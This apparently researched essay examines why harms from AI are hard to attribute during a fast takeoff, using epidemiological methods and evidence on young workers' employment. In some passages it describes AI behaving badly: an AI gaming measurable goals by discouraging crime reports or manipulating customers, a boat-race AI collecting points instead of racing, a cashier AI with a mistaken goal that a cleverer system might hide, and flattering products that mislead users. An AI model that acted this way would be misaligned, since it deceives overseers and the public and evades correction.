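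Building AI can affect people before anyone uses it. Carollo and colleagues found that demand from data centres had pushed up the prices of memory chips, and that price rises linked to AI were large enough to add to overall inflation. In Furman's simulation, the extra demand leads the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, which discourages house building. National interest rates affect every American household, so Furman had no unaffected group to observe and had to use a model to estimate the economy without the AI boom.

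The hardest effects to trace may come from models that a company uses internally but hasn't released, because outsiders can't suspect a system they don't know about. If an unreleased model wrote a security flaw into a widely used product, the victims might find the flaw and assume a person had made it. The break-in at Hugging Face left logs, but a subtle error in ordinary code might leave no evidence that AI was involved.

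A fast takeoff would make this gap more important. Suppose a company uses each new system internally for six months before releasing it. If the efficiency of AI software doubles every six months, the company's best internal software is about twice as efficient as what the public can use. If the doubling time fell to one month, as Eth and Davidson think it might after full automation, the internal software would be 64 times as efficient. Outside researchers who tested only public models would be studying software far behind the systems that might be causing the effects. The company's own staff could trace those effects sooner if they had kept records of what each system did.

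## Why a short transition makes harms hard to trace

Even when a harmful AI system is public and widely used, it takes time to show what harm it has done. Suppose criminals start using AI to clone people's voices and phone their relatives to ask for money. Before anyone can establish that AI has increased phone fraud, people have to lose money and report it to someone who counts such reports. The count has to rise more than it does in an ordinary bad year. Researchers then have to estimate how many people would have lost money without AI, and other experts and officials have to accept the estimate.

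### From a harm to an accepted finding

Some harms take years to appear. If a chatbot tells a patient that a cancerous mole is harmless, the patient may not fall seriously ill for several years. A pupil who lets AI write every essay may not discover how little they learned until their first job. Faster AI progress doesn't shorten these delays, so few of these harms would have appeared by the end of a one-year takeoff.

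Somebody has to record a harm in a useful form before it can be traced. A victim of voice cloning may never learn that the voice was artificial, and an old police form won't have a question about it. The police can add one, but they then need at least a year of answers to see a trend. Changing an existing question can also make new answers hard to compare with earlier ones, as happened in the US Census Bureau's survey of AI use. New kinds of harm would appear more often in a fast takeoff, so agencies would have to choose more often between keeping outdated questions and having only short runs of data.

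Once a harm is recorded, it still has to stand out from normal variation. If monthly fraud reports typically vary by about 5% either way, a 10% rise is noticeable within a month or so, but a 2% rise is not. Researchers can detect smaller rises by averaging over more months, because random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of months. A 2% rise therefore takes about 25 months to become as clear as a 10% rise is after one. Averaging works only if little else changes during those 25 months, which wouldn't be the case in a fast takeoff.

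People also have to accept the result. Other researchers will want to repeat the analysis, and companies may dispute it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* gives the complexity of AI supply chains as one reason causal evidence is hard to produce. A fraud using a cloned voice might involve one company's model, another company's app, a phone network and a bank, and each company can argue that the harm began elsewhere.

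AI could shorten some of these delays, for example by reading thousands of fraud reports in an afternoon and running the statistics. But it can't analyse harms that haven't appeared yet, and officials may hesitate to accept an AI system's analysis of harms caused by AI.

### The attributable fraction

Epidemiologists have a standard measure of how much of a harm comes from one cause:

attributable fraction = (p1 − p0) / p1

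p1 is the risk people actually faced, and p0 is the risk the same people would have faced without the cause. Suppose 3% of a bank's 100,000 customers lose money to phone fraud in a year, and 2% would have lost money if voice cloning did not exist. The attributable fraction is (3 − 2)/3, or one third, so voice cloning accounts for 1,000 of the 3,000 victims. The calculation doesn't identify those 1,000 people, which matters in court cases.

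Nobody can observe p0, which *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* defines as the risk if someone had set the cause to its baseline level. That risk can differ from the risk among people who happened to avoid the cause, but researchers usually have to estimate p0 from such people or from an earlier period. The estimate is reliable only if all other causes affect both groups equally, an assumption that *Attributable Risk to Assess the Health Impact of Air Pollution* states explicitly. Otherwise, the formula can produce nonsense. In an example from *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, it would make heart disease "attributable" to doctor visits only because people with heart trouble see doctors more often.

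A small error in p0 greatly changes the estimate of how much fraud voice cloning caused. If the bank's true p0 were 2.5% instead of 2%, voice cloning would account for a sixth of the fraud, and if it were 1.5%, voice cloning would account for half.

The formula can also miss harms that AI merely brings forward. *Causal models in epidemiology* explains that the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins showed in 1988 that the usual methods can't detect cases that would have occurred anyway but that the exposure made happen sooner. Suppose criminals would have found a flaw in hospital software in 2030, and AI helps them find it in 2027. Researchers studying break-ins over the whole decade might count the same number with and without AI and conclude that AI did no harm, although hospitals had three fewer years to prepare. This error could be common in a fast takeoff, because much of a takeoff's effect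 is to make things happen sooner.

The phrase "without AI" is also ambiguous. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) argues that better statistics can't resolve such ambiguities and that researchers have to specify an intervention that would remove the cause. For voice cloning, p0 could be the risk if nobody had invented the technology, if one country had banned it, or if banks had phoned customers back before every large transfer. A national ban might prevent only a few of the 1,000 cases if criminals could use foreign software. So even if researchers find that AI caused a third of the fraud, the available remedies might prevent much less than a third.

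### Many causes at once

When several things change in the same year, a comparison with the year before can't separate their effects. Suppose the share of customers defrauded rises from 2% to 3% in a year when voice cloning spreads and banks introduce instant payments, which make stolen money harder to recover. If instant payments raised the rate by 0.6 percentage points and voice cloning by 0.4, the true attributable fraction for voice cloning is 13% (0.4 out of 3), but a before-and-after comparison gives 33%. If instant payments had arrived two years earlier, the comparison would have started from 2.6% and given the right answer.

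A takeoff that compressed a decade of technology into a year would put many such changes into the same twelve months. Some of them would be indirect effects of AI. If an AI system designed the instant payment service, for instance, researchers would have to decide whether to attribute its 0.6 percentage points to AI as well.

Harms can also make one another worse. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) examines how harms such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment could together do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. When harms interact this way, no single division of the blame is correct. Suppose a cyberattack alone would cause 10 extra deaths at a hospital and a staff shortage alone would also cause 10, but together they cause 60, because there are too few nurses to do by hand what the computers did. Preventing either one would have saved 50 lives,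 so the attributable fraction is 83% for each cause, and the two add up to far more than 100%.

Bales is mainly concerned that some harms would weaken society's ability to deal with the others. Covid took up so much of Britain's governmental, medical and scientific capacity that its health services at times had little to spare. A series of AI-enabled attacks could similarly occupy the people who would otherwise investigate AI's slower effects, and disinformation could make the public less willing to believe their findings. Inequality could shield wealthy people from the damage, so those with the most power to act would be among the last to notice it.

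Bales assumes that change will be slow enough for people to follow, at least with AI tools and more agile institutions, so his argument doesn't need a fast takeoff. Faster change would give society less time to recover between crises. But Bales argues only that such a catastrophe is plausible, and he sets aside most of the ways AI might help. AI that strengthened cyberdefence or ran public services well could leave investigators with more capacity than they have now.

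### Comparison groups that disappear

The most reliable way to estimate p0 is to find people who don't use AI but are otherwise similar to those who do. METR (2026) lost such a comparison in the middle of an experiment on how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. Developers listed tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly decided which ones they could do with AI. In the first study, in early 2025, the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

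METR began a larger study that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then, many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR estimated that AI cut the time taken by 18% among developers who had been in the first study and by 4% among new recruits, but both estimates were compatible with a slowdown of up to 9%. METR concluded that the results were very weak evidence of how much AI helped and probably understated it, since the people and tasks that benefited most were missing.

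The same problem would affect an experiment that measured a harm instead of a benefit. In a study of whether relying on AI makes programmers worse at finding their own mistakes, the most reliant programmers would be the least willing to join the group without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder, and it is considering shorter, better-paid experiments. Better pay may solve the problem for a few dozen programmers, but it can't create an unexposed group for a harm that reaches people through other people's use of AI, such as voice-cloning fraud.

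### Findings about older models

Most published research on AI concerns models that newer ones have already replaced. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, studied 1,845 publications that compared language models or tested them against benchmarks or people. Of the 2026 publications whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after that successor. In an earlier analysis of 5,343 medical papers, which Gabashvili cites, the newest model in each paper was typically 14.2 months old at publication. At the rate METR estimates, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about fifteenfold in that time.

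Most of the delay comes from choosing a model, doing the study and writing it up, so faster peer review would help only to a limited extent. Among journal articles that came out after their model's successor, 81% of those with usable dates reached the journal after the successor was available. The models in preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for a journal, were about 109 days newer than those in manuscripts arriving at journals, so publishing early can save some months.

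The delay is growing in medicine. By the second quarter of 2026, medical studies appeared on average about 18 months after the release of the newest model family they named, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026). The average would have been almost 33 months if researchers had kept studying the same mix of model families as in 2023. They are switching to newer models, but too slowly to stop the delay from growing.

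Readers may not realise how old the evidence is. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education, and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of particular models. Only 18% of the papers whose full text they could check stated when the tests took place. The typical paper tested models that scored 10.45 points lower on Epoch AI's capabilities index than the best model then available, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Among the 746 scored papers that gave a test date, the gap was only 3.52 points, so the larger figure may partly reflect errors in guessing the missing dates.

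A study published in 2027 can establish that a hospital's 2025 software caused wrong diagnoses, even if the software has since been replaced, and the injured patients still have an interest in the answer. Deciding what to do next is harder, because the company can reply that its current model no longer has the fault. Nobody outside the company may be able to check this until another study is finished, by which time there will be another model. Similarly, a finding that a model caused no harm in 2025 may not apply to its successor, which people may trust with much more dangerous work.

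### An illustration of the delay

A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how the speed at which a harm grows affects what society knows about it. Suppose AI at first increases an existing problem, such as fraud, by 1% of its baseline level, and this addition then doubles at regular intervals. It becomes visible in the statistics when it reaches 10% of the baseline, and researchers need another 12 months to trace it to AI and publish the result.

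| The harm doubles every | Visible after | Published after | Size on publication, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 months | 22 months | 160% |
| 6 months | 20 months | 32 months | 40% |
| 12 months | 40 months | 52 months | 20% |
| 24 months | 80 months | 92 months | 14% |

The fastest harm is traced to AI almost six years sooner than the slowest, so speed doesn't prevent this kind of harm from being traced. But a faster harm is far larger by the time the evidence is published. AI would then account for 62% of all fraud in the fastest case and 12% in the slowest.

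The total damage up to that point differs much less, because the slow harm has lasted much longer. The extra fraud adds up to about seven months' worth of ordinary fraud in the fastest case and about four and a half months' worth in the slowest. The cases differ mainly in how large the harm becomes afterward. If governments took another six months to act and the harm kept growing at the same rate, it would reach 640% of the baseline in the fastest case and 17% in the slowest.

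The best way to limit the harm also depends on how fast it grows. For the fastest harm, cutting the time from detection to publication from 12 months to three would reduce its level at publication from 160% of the baseline to 20%, while better statistics that detect the harm at 5% instead of 10% would reduce it only to 80%. For the slowest harm, better statistics would reduce the level from 14% to 7%, while faster publication would reduce it only to 11%.

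No harm doubles every three months for long, because criminals run out of victims and people start to take precautions. Harm also wouldn't necessarily grow as fast as AI's abilities, since much of it depends on how quickly people adopt AI. The detection threshold probably wouldn't stay at 10%. If a turbulent economy raised it to 20%, the fastest harm would reach 320% of the baseline before anyone published findings on it.

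In an 18-month takeoff, a harm such as fraud would be visible for the last eight months if it began on the first day and doubled every three months. People would know that fraud was rising but would not have reliable evidence of the cause until four months after the takeoff ended.

### Harms that nobody counts

This calculation assumes that somebody counts the harm accurately. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a future in which this assumption stops being true. AI is better at pursuing goals that people can easily measure than goals they can't, because it can try many strategies and keep whichever ones raise the score. Police forces that use AI to reduce reported crime might at first prevent more crimes, but they could eventually find it easier to discourage people from reporting them. Companies could learn to raise profits by manipulating customers, and politicians could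 learn to pass laws that only appear to solve problems. A researcher looking for harm in the official figures would then see an improvement.

People would get richer for a while, and experts would honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong. Much of the change would resemble familiar problems such as corporate lobbying. Christiano therefore suggests that there may be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails". Many ordinary people would feel that something was wrong and demand reform, but their demands generally wouldn't be well directed.

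Christiano expected these problems to be worse if progress was fast. In the comments on the essay, he wrote that the period when people could still have changed course might look brief to an onlooker, because he expected the most dangerous AI to arrive only shortly before an explosion in technology. If takeoff were fast enough, AI would have little time to spread through society, and much of the same process could take place inside an AI company, where public statistics would not capture it.

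*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society even if AI improved gradually. Governments and markets serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over those roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want. The effects would also spread from one part of society to another. A company that replaced its staff with AI could use the profits to lobby for weaker labour laws, which would make it easier for other companies to replace their staff too. If wages then fell, AI, the lobbying and the new laws would all have contributed, and a researcher could attribute the fall to any of them.

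Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure this loss of influence but acknowledge that there is often no external standard to measure it against. They suggest tracking AI's share of national income, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of laws. All three could rise without doing harm, for instance if AI made better decisions and people remained free to overrule them. They list how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them as an unsolved problem. If they are right, some harms would probably be hard to trace even over several decades. A long transition would at least give researchers time to develop such measures and see whether they predicted anything.

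Ord worries that larger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from moderately powerful ones. Ord suggests that governments might limit how much AI's abilities can increase per month or require a pause at certain levels. A pause would give slow harms time to appear and researchers time to study a model before its successor replaced it. It would work only if people used the model during the pause, since a model that stays inside its developer's laboratory produces no evidence about its effects on everyone else.

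### Large effects and public blame

Harms large enough to matter may be obvious without careful statistics, and the fraud example partly supports this. Suppose researchers can't rule out that causes other than AI raised fraud by up to 30%. If fraud has risen by 14%, those causes could explain the whole increase. If it has risen by 160%, AI must account for at least half of the current total. A large effect can therefore be attributed to AI despite a good deal of uncertainty about p0, and a fast-growing harm may be easier to attribute by the time it is large.

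The argument from size is weaker when other conditions are less stable. If other causes might have doubled fraud, AI's minimum share falls to 23%, and such a doubling is more plausible in a year that contains a decade's worth of new technology. The argument is also weaker for harms that are spread out. A nationwide power cut would be hard to miss, but a small loss of trust in every institution could do more damage without producing a striking figure.

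Tracing harms to their causes matters even if a hostile public will blame AI whatever the evidence. That blame might be enough to bring about a general remedy, such as slowing down all AI development, which doesn't require knowing which system caused which harm. But a targeted remedy does require it. A government that blamed AI diagnosis for deaths caused by staff shortages might ban a tool that was saving lives and do nothing about the shortage. A few false accusations would also make it easier for companies to dismiss the true ones.

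The public might not blame AI at all. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply to Kulveit and colleagues, describes a scenario meant to make their case as convincing as possible. People come to like AI products that flatter them and ignore rigorous studies showing that these products mislead them. Developers do less and less research on the harm because it would make them look bad. As a historical example of economic power working against the public interest, Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its wealth to influence government policy and public attitudes.

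The same reply nonetheless argues that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait. Because the problem would develop slowly, people would understand it much better once it had begun, and they could use powerful AI to help solve it. Carl Shulman argued similarly in the comments on Christiano's essay that a society with fairly trustworthy AI would immediately use it to build more trustworthy AI and undo earlier damage. This is a good argument if the harm is slow and the AI is honest. It is much weaker in a short takeoff, where people might have only months to notice the problem, and it fails if the AI used to investigate has the same faults as the AI being investigated.

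### Accidents as warnings

Many people who are relatively optimistic about AI expect early accidents, often called warning shots, to reveal its dangers before it can do irreversible damage. An accident is in some ways better evidence than a gradual harm, because it happens at a definite time and place and investigators can often examine the system involved. Bales allows that dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation that also prevents other harms.

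AI safety researchers have argued on an internet forum about whether people would draw the right lesson from an AI failure. One of them imagined an AI cashier that gives free food to customers who mention a recent break-up. The restaurants lose millions of dollars and take the system offline. After a few months, engineers discover that it had learned to value tips a hundred times as much as ordinary payments, and that customers who tricked it felt guilty and tipped generously. In this scenario, safety researchers recognise a general danger, that a capable system can pursue a goal its designers never intended, and word spreads through the leading AI companies.

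A more pessimistic researcher replied that such examples already existed. In a well-known experiment, an AI that was supposed to win a boat race went round in circles collecting points instead. The optimist agreed that the boat race had been influential but wanted to reserve the term "warning shot" for accidents with serious economic costs. The pessimist doubted that companies would respond well even to those. They might make an easy repair that left the underlying problem in place, or decide that the AI had failed because it wasn't clever enough and build a cleverer one. In the cashier's case, the cleverer AI could have the same mistaken goal and be better at hiding it.

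The pessimist also thought that several months was too long to spend finding the cause. The optimist answered that the cashier was a weak system from before the world had started to change quickly, when a few months would still be a short time. He expected some useful warnings later too, because companies would have adapted to the faster pace, but he was much more pessimistic about a truly fast takeoff. Much of their disagreement about accidents was therefore about the speed of takeoff.

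Warnings may also be rare because people are good at preventing small accidents. Christiano points out that if companies quickly fix every minor failure, there may be no medium-sized failures before a catastrophe. Each fix is sensible, but together the fixes could remove the evidence that would have persuaded governments to pay for a more thorough solution.

The forum discussion ended with a related worry that a company might release a dangerous system partly because no earlier system had caused an accident. Even the optimist thought this quite likely, although he expected the company to rely more on the general trend in AI's abilities. A clean record is stronger evidence of safety the longer a system has been in use. Suppose a dangerous system has a 5% chance of causing a visible accident in any given month. After two years, only about 29% of such systems would still have a clean record,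 so the lack of accidents would be real evidence of safety. After one month, 95% would still have one, and in a fast takeoff the next model might replace a system after only a month.

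## Employment as a test of whether harm can be traced to AI

Job losses leave more records than most other harms AI might cause. Employers record what they pay each worker, and the US government has surveyed households about work every month for decades. If researchers can't tell whether people have lost jobs because of AI, they will probably find it even harder to trace gradual harms that nobody counts every month. The American evidence comes mainly from the reasons employers give for layoffs, payroll records and household surveys, and so far these sources support different conclusions.

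### Employers' stated reasons

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. From January to November 2026, employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). That was about 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

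Total cuts fell over the same period to 692,510 through November, 41% fewer than the 1,170,821 of a year earlier (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). A falling total raises AI's share even if the number of AI cuts stays the same. More than half of the fall came from government, where cuts dropped by 92%, but that drop explains only a little of the rise in AI's share. Assuming none of the AI cuts were in government, AI's share of non-government cuts still rose from about 6% to 21%.

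The monthly figures vary widely. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. The almost seventeenfold increase from October to November does not reflect an equal increase in AI's ability to replace people. Insurers and makers of consumer products accounted for much of the November rise. One of them, Procter & Gamble, named AI among its reasons for shrinking its product supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Some announced cuts are therefore years away, and some may never happen.

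Companies may blame job cuts on AI when the cause is something else, since investors would probably rather hear about automation than about falling sales. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) cites the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who called AI a convenient scapegoat and said that until December 2025 it was "not actually good enough" to do the jobs that companies were cutting. Andreessen invests in AI companies, so he has a reason to play down job losses from AI.

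A company may also cut jobs to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that keeps the layoff count, said in April that money for jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was taking over the work (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). By the counterfactual standard, AI caused these losses if the company would have kept the workers had it not spent money on AI, even if no software does any of their work.

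Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, but their count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs left unfilled when people leave. Employers who do replace workers with AI may also call it "restructuring" to avoid bad publicity.

Errors in counting the jobs lost to AI can partly cancel out. Suppose an insurer lays off fifty clerks and blames AI, although forty of them would have lost their jobs anyway. AI caused only ten of the layoffs, so the reported count is five times too high. If AI also led the insurer not to hire thirty trainees, the true loss is forty jobs, and the count of fifty is nearly right by accident. Nobody knows how often this happens across the economy. A law that made employers disclose AI layoffs would make the count more complete, but it would still depend on the reasons employers give.

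Goldman's own model estimated that, as of June, AI was reducing net employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. Challenger's count for 2026 is close to that, averaging about 13,000 cuts a month, but Goldman's net figure subtracts jobs that AI creates and can include hires that never happened. Neither figure covers construction, where Goldman estimates that data centres have raised employment by 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022.

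### Payroll records

Payroll records show who had a job and when, however employers explain their staffing decisions. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to look for early effects of AI. They published the study in August 2025 and revised it a year later. The revision follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month.

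The economists couldn't see which firms used AI because ADP had removed the firms' names, so they compared occupations by their exposure to AI, an estimate of how much of the work AI could do. Their main measure uses GPT-4's ratings of the tasks in each occupation. Software developers and customer service staff score high, and nursing aides score low. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure and tracked employment in each group from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

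Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% from its 2022 level in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had about 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others. Workers over 25 showed no comparable gap. The economists found no sign of broad displacement, since total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

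By the study's current method, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. Earlier versions reported 13% and then 16%, but they used a different calculation that allowed for changes at each firm, so comparing 13% with 19% would wrongly suggest that the gap grew by about half in a year.

A 19% gap doesn't mean that AI destroyed 19% of these jobs, because the gap also widens when workers shift to less exposed occupations. If 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others, and ten move from the first group to the second, employment becomes 90 and 110, an 18% gap with nobody out of work. Some such shift may have happened, since total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%. But it probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because less exposed occupations grew by similar amounts among older workers. That wouldn't be expected if the growth among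 young workers came mainly from people who couldn't find jobs in exposed occupations.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed occupations. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. If AI were pushing out people who already had these jobs, that rate should have risen. The payroll study therefore found mostly reduced hiring, which Challenger's count misses.

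Data on how people use AI give the best reason to suspect that AI is involved. Anthropic classifies requests to its model Claude by whether the user wants a task done for them or wants help doing it. In occupations where use of the first kind was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. The difference was about 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and smaller still for older workers. Occupations where people mostly used AI for help showed no such decline. Higher interest rates wouldn't obviously produce this pattern.

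Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, compared industries instead of occupations, using US government employment records, and also found that greater exposure to AI was associated with lower early-career employment and fewer hires in most sectors. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger that also found a decline in junior employment.

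Tucker's results are consistent with an immediate effect on hiring after ChatGPT's release, which is hard to explain if AI was doing the work. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* points out that very few firms were using AI even in September 2023. Employers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to take over the work soon, or the few early users may have been the firms that would otherwise have hired the most graduates. The decline could also have had another cause and started at about the same time by coincidence.

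### Rival explanations for the gap

In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), their summary of the revised study, the Stanford economists write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI caused the gap. The table shows how the result changes when they allow for other differences between occupations. It compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth, using firms in ADP's records since 2018. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

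| Differences allowed for | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

With all three allowed for, the data are compatible with a gap as large as the original one and with no gap at all.

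The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. *Looking for the Ladder*, a January 2026 paper by two Google economists for the Economic Innovation Group, argues that the fall in young people's employment was a predictable result of the sharpest rise in rates in four decades. The payroll data give this explanation little support. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. But the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may understate how much the 2022 increases hurt office work.

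Remote work may make employers less willing to hire beginners if it leaves nobody in the office to train them. The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for College-Grad Unemployment* reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York considers remote work a driving force behind the rise in unemployment among young graduates. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and employment became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the ADP records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of young people among new hires. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements.

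The effects of remote work and AI on employment are hard to separate because the same jobs tend to be exposed to both. Only two occupations that people can do from home are in the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI. Firms that took up remote work were also more likely to adopt generative AI later, so remote work may have contributed to AI's effects as well as being an alternative explanation for changes in employment.

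Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees changes the result more than any other adjustment, and economists can reasonably disagree about whether to do it. The pandemic disrupted the education of people now in their early twenties. If that made employers warier of new graduates, adjusting for education removes a source of error, and 9 points is the better estimate. But AI may hurt young graduates because it is good at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that universities teach. Adjusting for education would then remove part of AI's own effect, and 18 points would be closer to the truth.

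Education can't easily explain the whole pattern, though. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment of young people still fell in those most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed. Where more than 70% have degrees, employment fell overall, and exposure made less difference.

**Earlier trends.** In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that exposure to AI had not meaningfully predicted young people's employment before language models came into wide use. The 2026 revision reports that some differences appeared earlier. Exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed ones between 2018–19 and the middle of 2020, when the pandemic hurt office work less than other work. They have since lost about 30 points, of which the first 13 only reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022 and the other 17 came afterwards.

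If the decline had been only a return to normal after the pandemic, it should have stopped around the time ChatGPT appeared. It continued for more than three years, which favours a lasting cause, and AI is a plausible one. But a slower trend could also have been under way. Employ America notes that recent graduates' employment advantage had been shrinking since the 2010s.

The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, than in ADP's records. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 percentage points in the ADP sample and about 2 in the survey, which is statistically compatible with zero. The two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most on education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows exposed occupations growing much faster than unexposed ones. Changes in how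 the Census Bureau weights survey responses may explain part of the difference between the sources, since the survey's unweighted gap is about 5 points. The evidence for a decline is therefore stronger for office industries than for the country as a whole.

Studies of the wider labour market have generally found little effect from AI. EIG's *All Quiet on the AI Front* used five measures of exposure to AI, looked at employment and at whether people changed jobs or stopped working, and found no clear signs of disruption. A July 2026 review by the Stanford institute SIEPR concluded that AI's overall effect on employment was small, though AI might explain part of young graduates' difficulties.

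### Household surveys

A household survey can count both people who lost a job and people who never got one. Fairlie and Wu, economists at UCLA, used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. They compared people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in education in June to August 2026 with the same group in those months of the previous four years. Most new graduates start looking for work in summer, when unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

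The unemployment rate for these graduates was 7.3% in summer 2026, compared with 6.3% in 2022 and 7.8% in 2024, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). Fairlie and Wu also counted people who wanted a job but had not recently looked for one. This added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but the rise in 2026 was still not statistically significant.

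Unemployment among recent graduates can stay level because a harm and an improvement cancel out, so Fairlie and Wu also compared recent graduates with two other groups. Graduates aged 30 to 49 have the same level of education but more experience. Young people without degrees are equally new to work but tend to have jobs less exposed to AI. If unemployment had risen by two percentage points among recent graduates and by half a point among older ones, the remaining 1.5 points would need an explanation specific to recent graduates. They found no significant rise relative to either group, but did find some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations with more remote work.

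AI could affect the comparison groups too. If graduates who can't find office jobs take work in shops and restaurants, they may push people without degrees into unemployment, and the difference between the groups will understate the harm. The same problem weakens the argument in the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, which takes rising unemployment among young people both with and without degrees as a sign that AI is not the main cause. Competition from displaced graduates would produce a similar pattern, although the report's interpretation is the most natural one.

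For a rough estimate of how large an effect such a survey could miss, suppose one summer's interviews contain as much information as 1,500 independent answers from recent graduates who are working or looking for work. If their unemployment rate is 7.3%, the margin of error for a change between two summers is about 1.9 percentage points. With 3,000 answers, it is still 1.3 points. The survey could therefore easily miss a one-point rise caused by AI, even though AI would then be responsible for about one in seven unemployed graduates.

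The starting year matters for the same reason. Only the summer of 2022 came before ChatGPT, and the rate has risen by one point since then, which is within either margin. Since 2024, the rate has fallen by half a point. But if AI began to reduce hiring in 2023, the 2024 figure already includes its effect, and comparing 2024 with 2026 would show only later changes. Fairlie and Wu are better able to detect a sudden jump in 2026 than a harm that built up over three years.

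Their result can be reconciled with the payroll study. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in ADP's sample in November 2022, 57 were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Those groups would now have about 63 workers if they had grown by 10%, but they have about 51, a shortfall of 12. If three of those 12 people were unemployed, the unemployment rate for this age group would be almost three points higher, which a household survey would probably detect. The survey might miss the increase if only one were unemployed.

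The other eleven may have taken different jobs, gone back to university or stopped wanting work. A graduate who hoped to be a programmer and now serves coffee counts as employed, and one who enrols for a master's degree is no longer in Fairlie and Wu's sample. Both may have lost something because of AI. Firms outside ADP's sample may also have hired many of the missing workers, in which case the harm was smaller than the payroll records suggest.

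Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research on California unemployment insurance claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs, but the ADP records show no rise in departures among exposed young workers. The two studies cover different people, so both could be right.

### How long the answer has taken

Four years after ChatGPT's release, economists still disagree about whether AI has reduced young people's employment. The first version of the payroll study appeared 33 months after the release, and economists have argued about what it means for the 16 months since. If AI began to reduce hiring in early 2023, the attribution delay is already more than three and a half years, over twice the length of an 18-month takeoff.

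The delay would be shorter if Andreessen is right that AI couldn't do these jobs until December 2025. Any real replacement of workers by AI would then be only about a year old, and something else would have caused most of the gap before then. Even this shorter delay is as long as the takeoff in the original *AI 2027* scenario, and the question is still open.

The main difficulty is estimating what would have happened without AI, rather than slow data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published results for June 2026 in August, and Fairlie and Wu published theirs for August in September. Another year of the same payroll records would show whether the gap is still growing, but not whether to control for education.

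Economists could make more progress by comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. Such studies have problems too, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a firm that is already planning to shrink may be more inclined to adopt it. Firms may also cut hiring before they adopt AI because they expect to need fewer people later.

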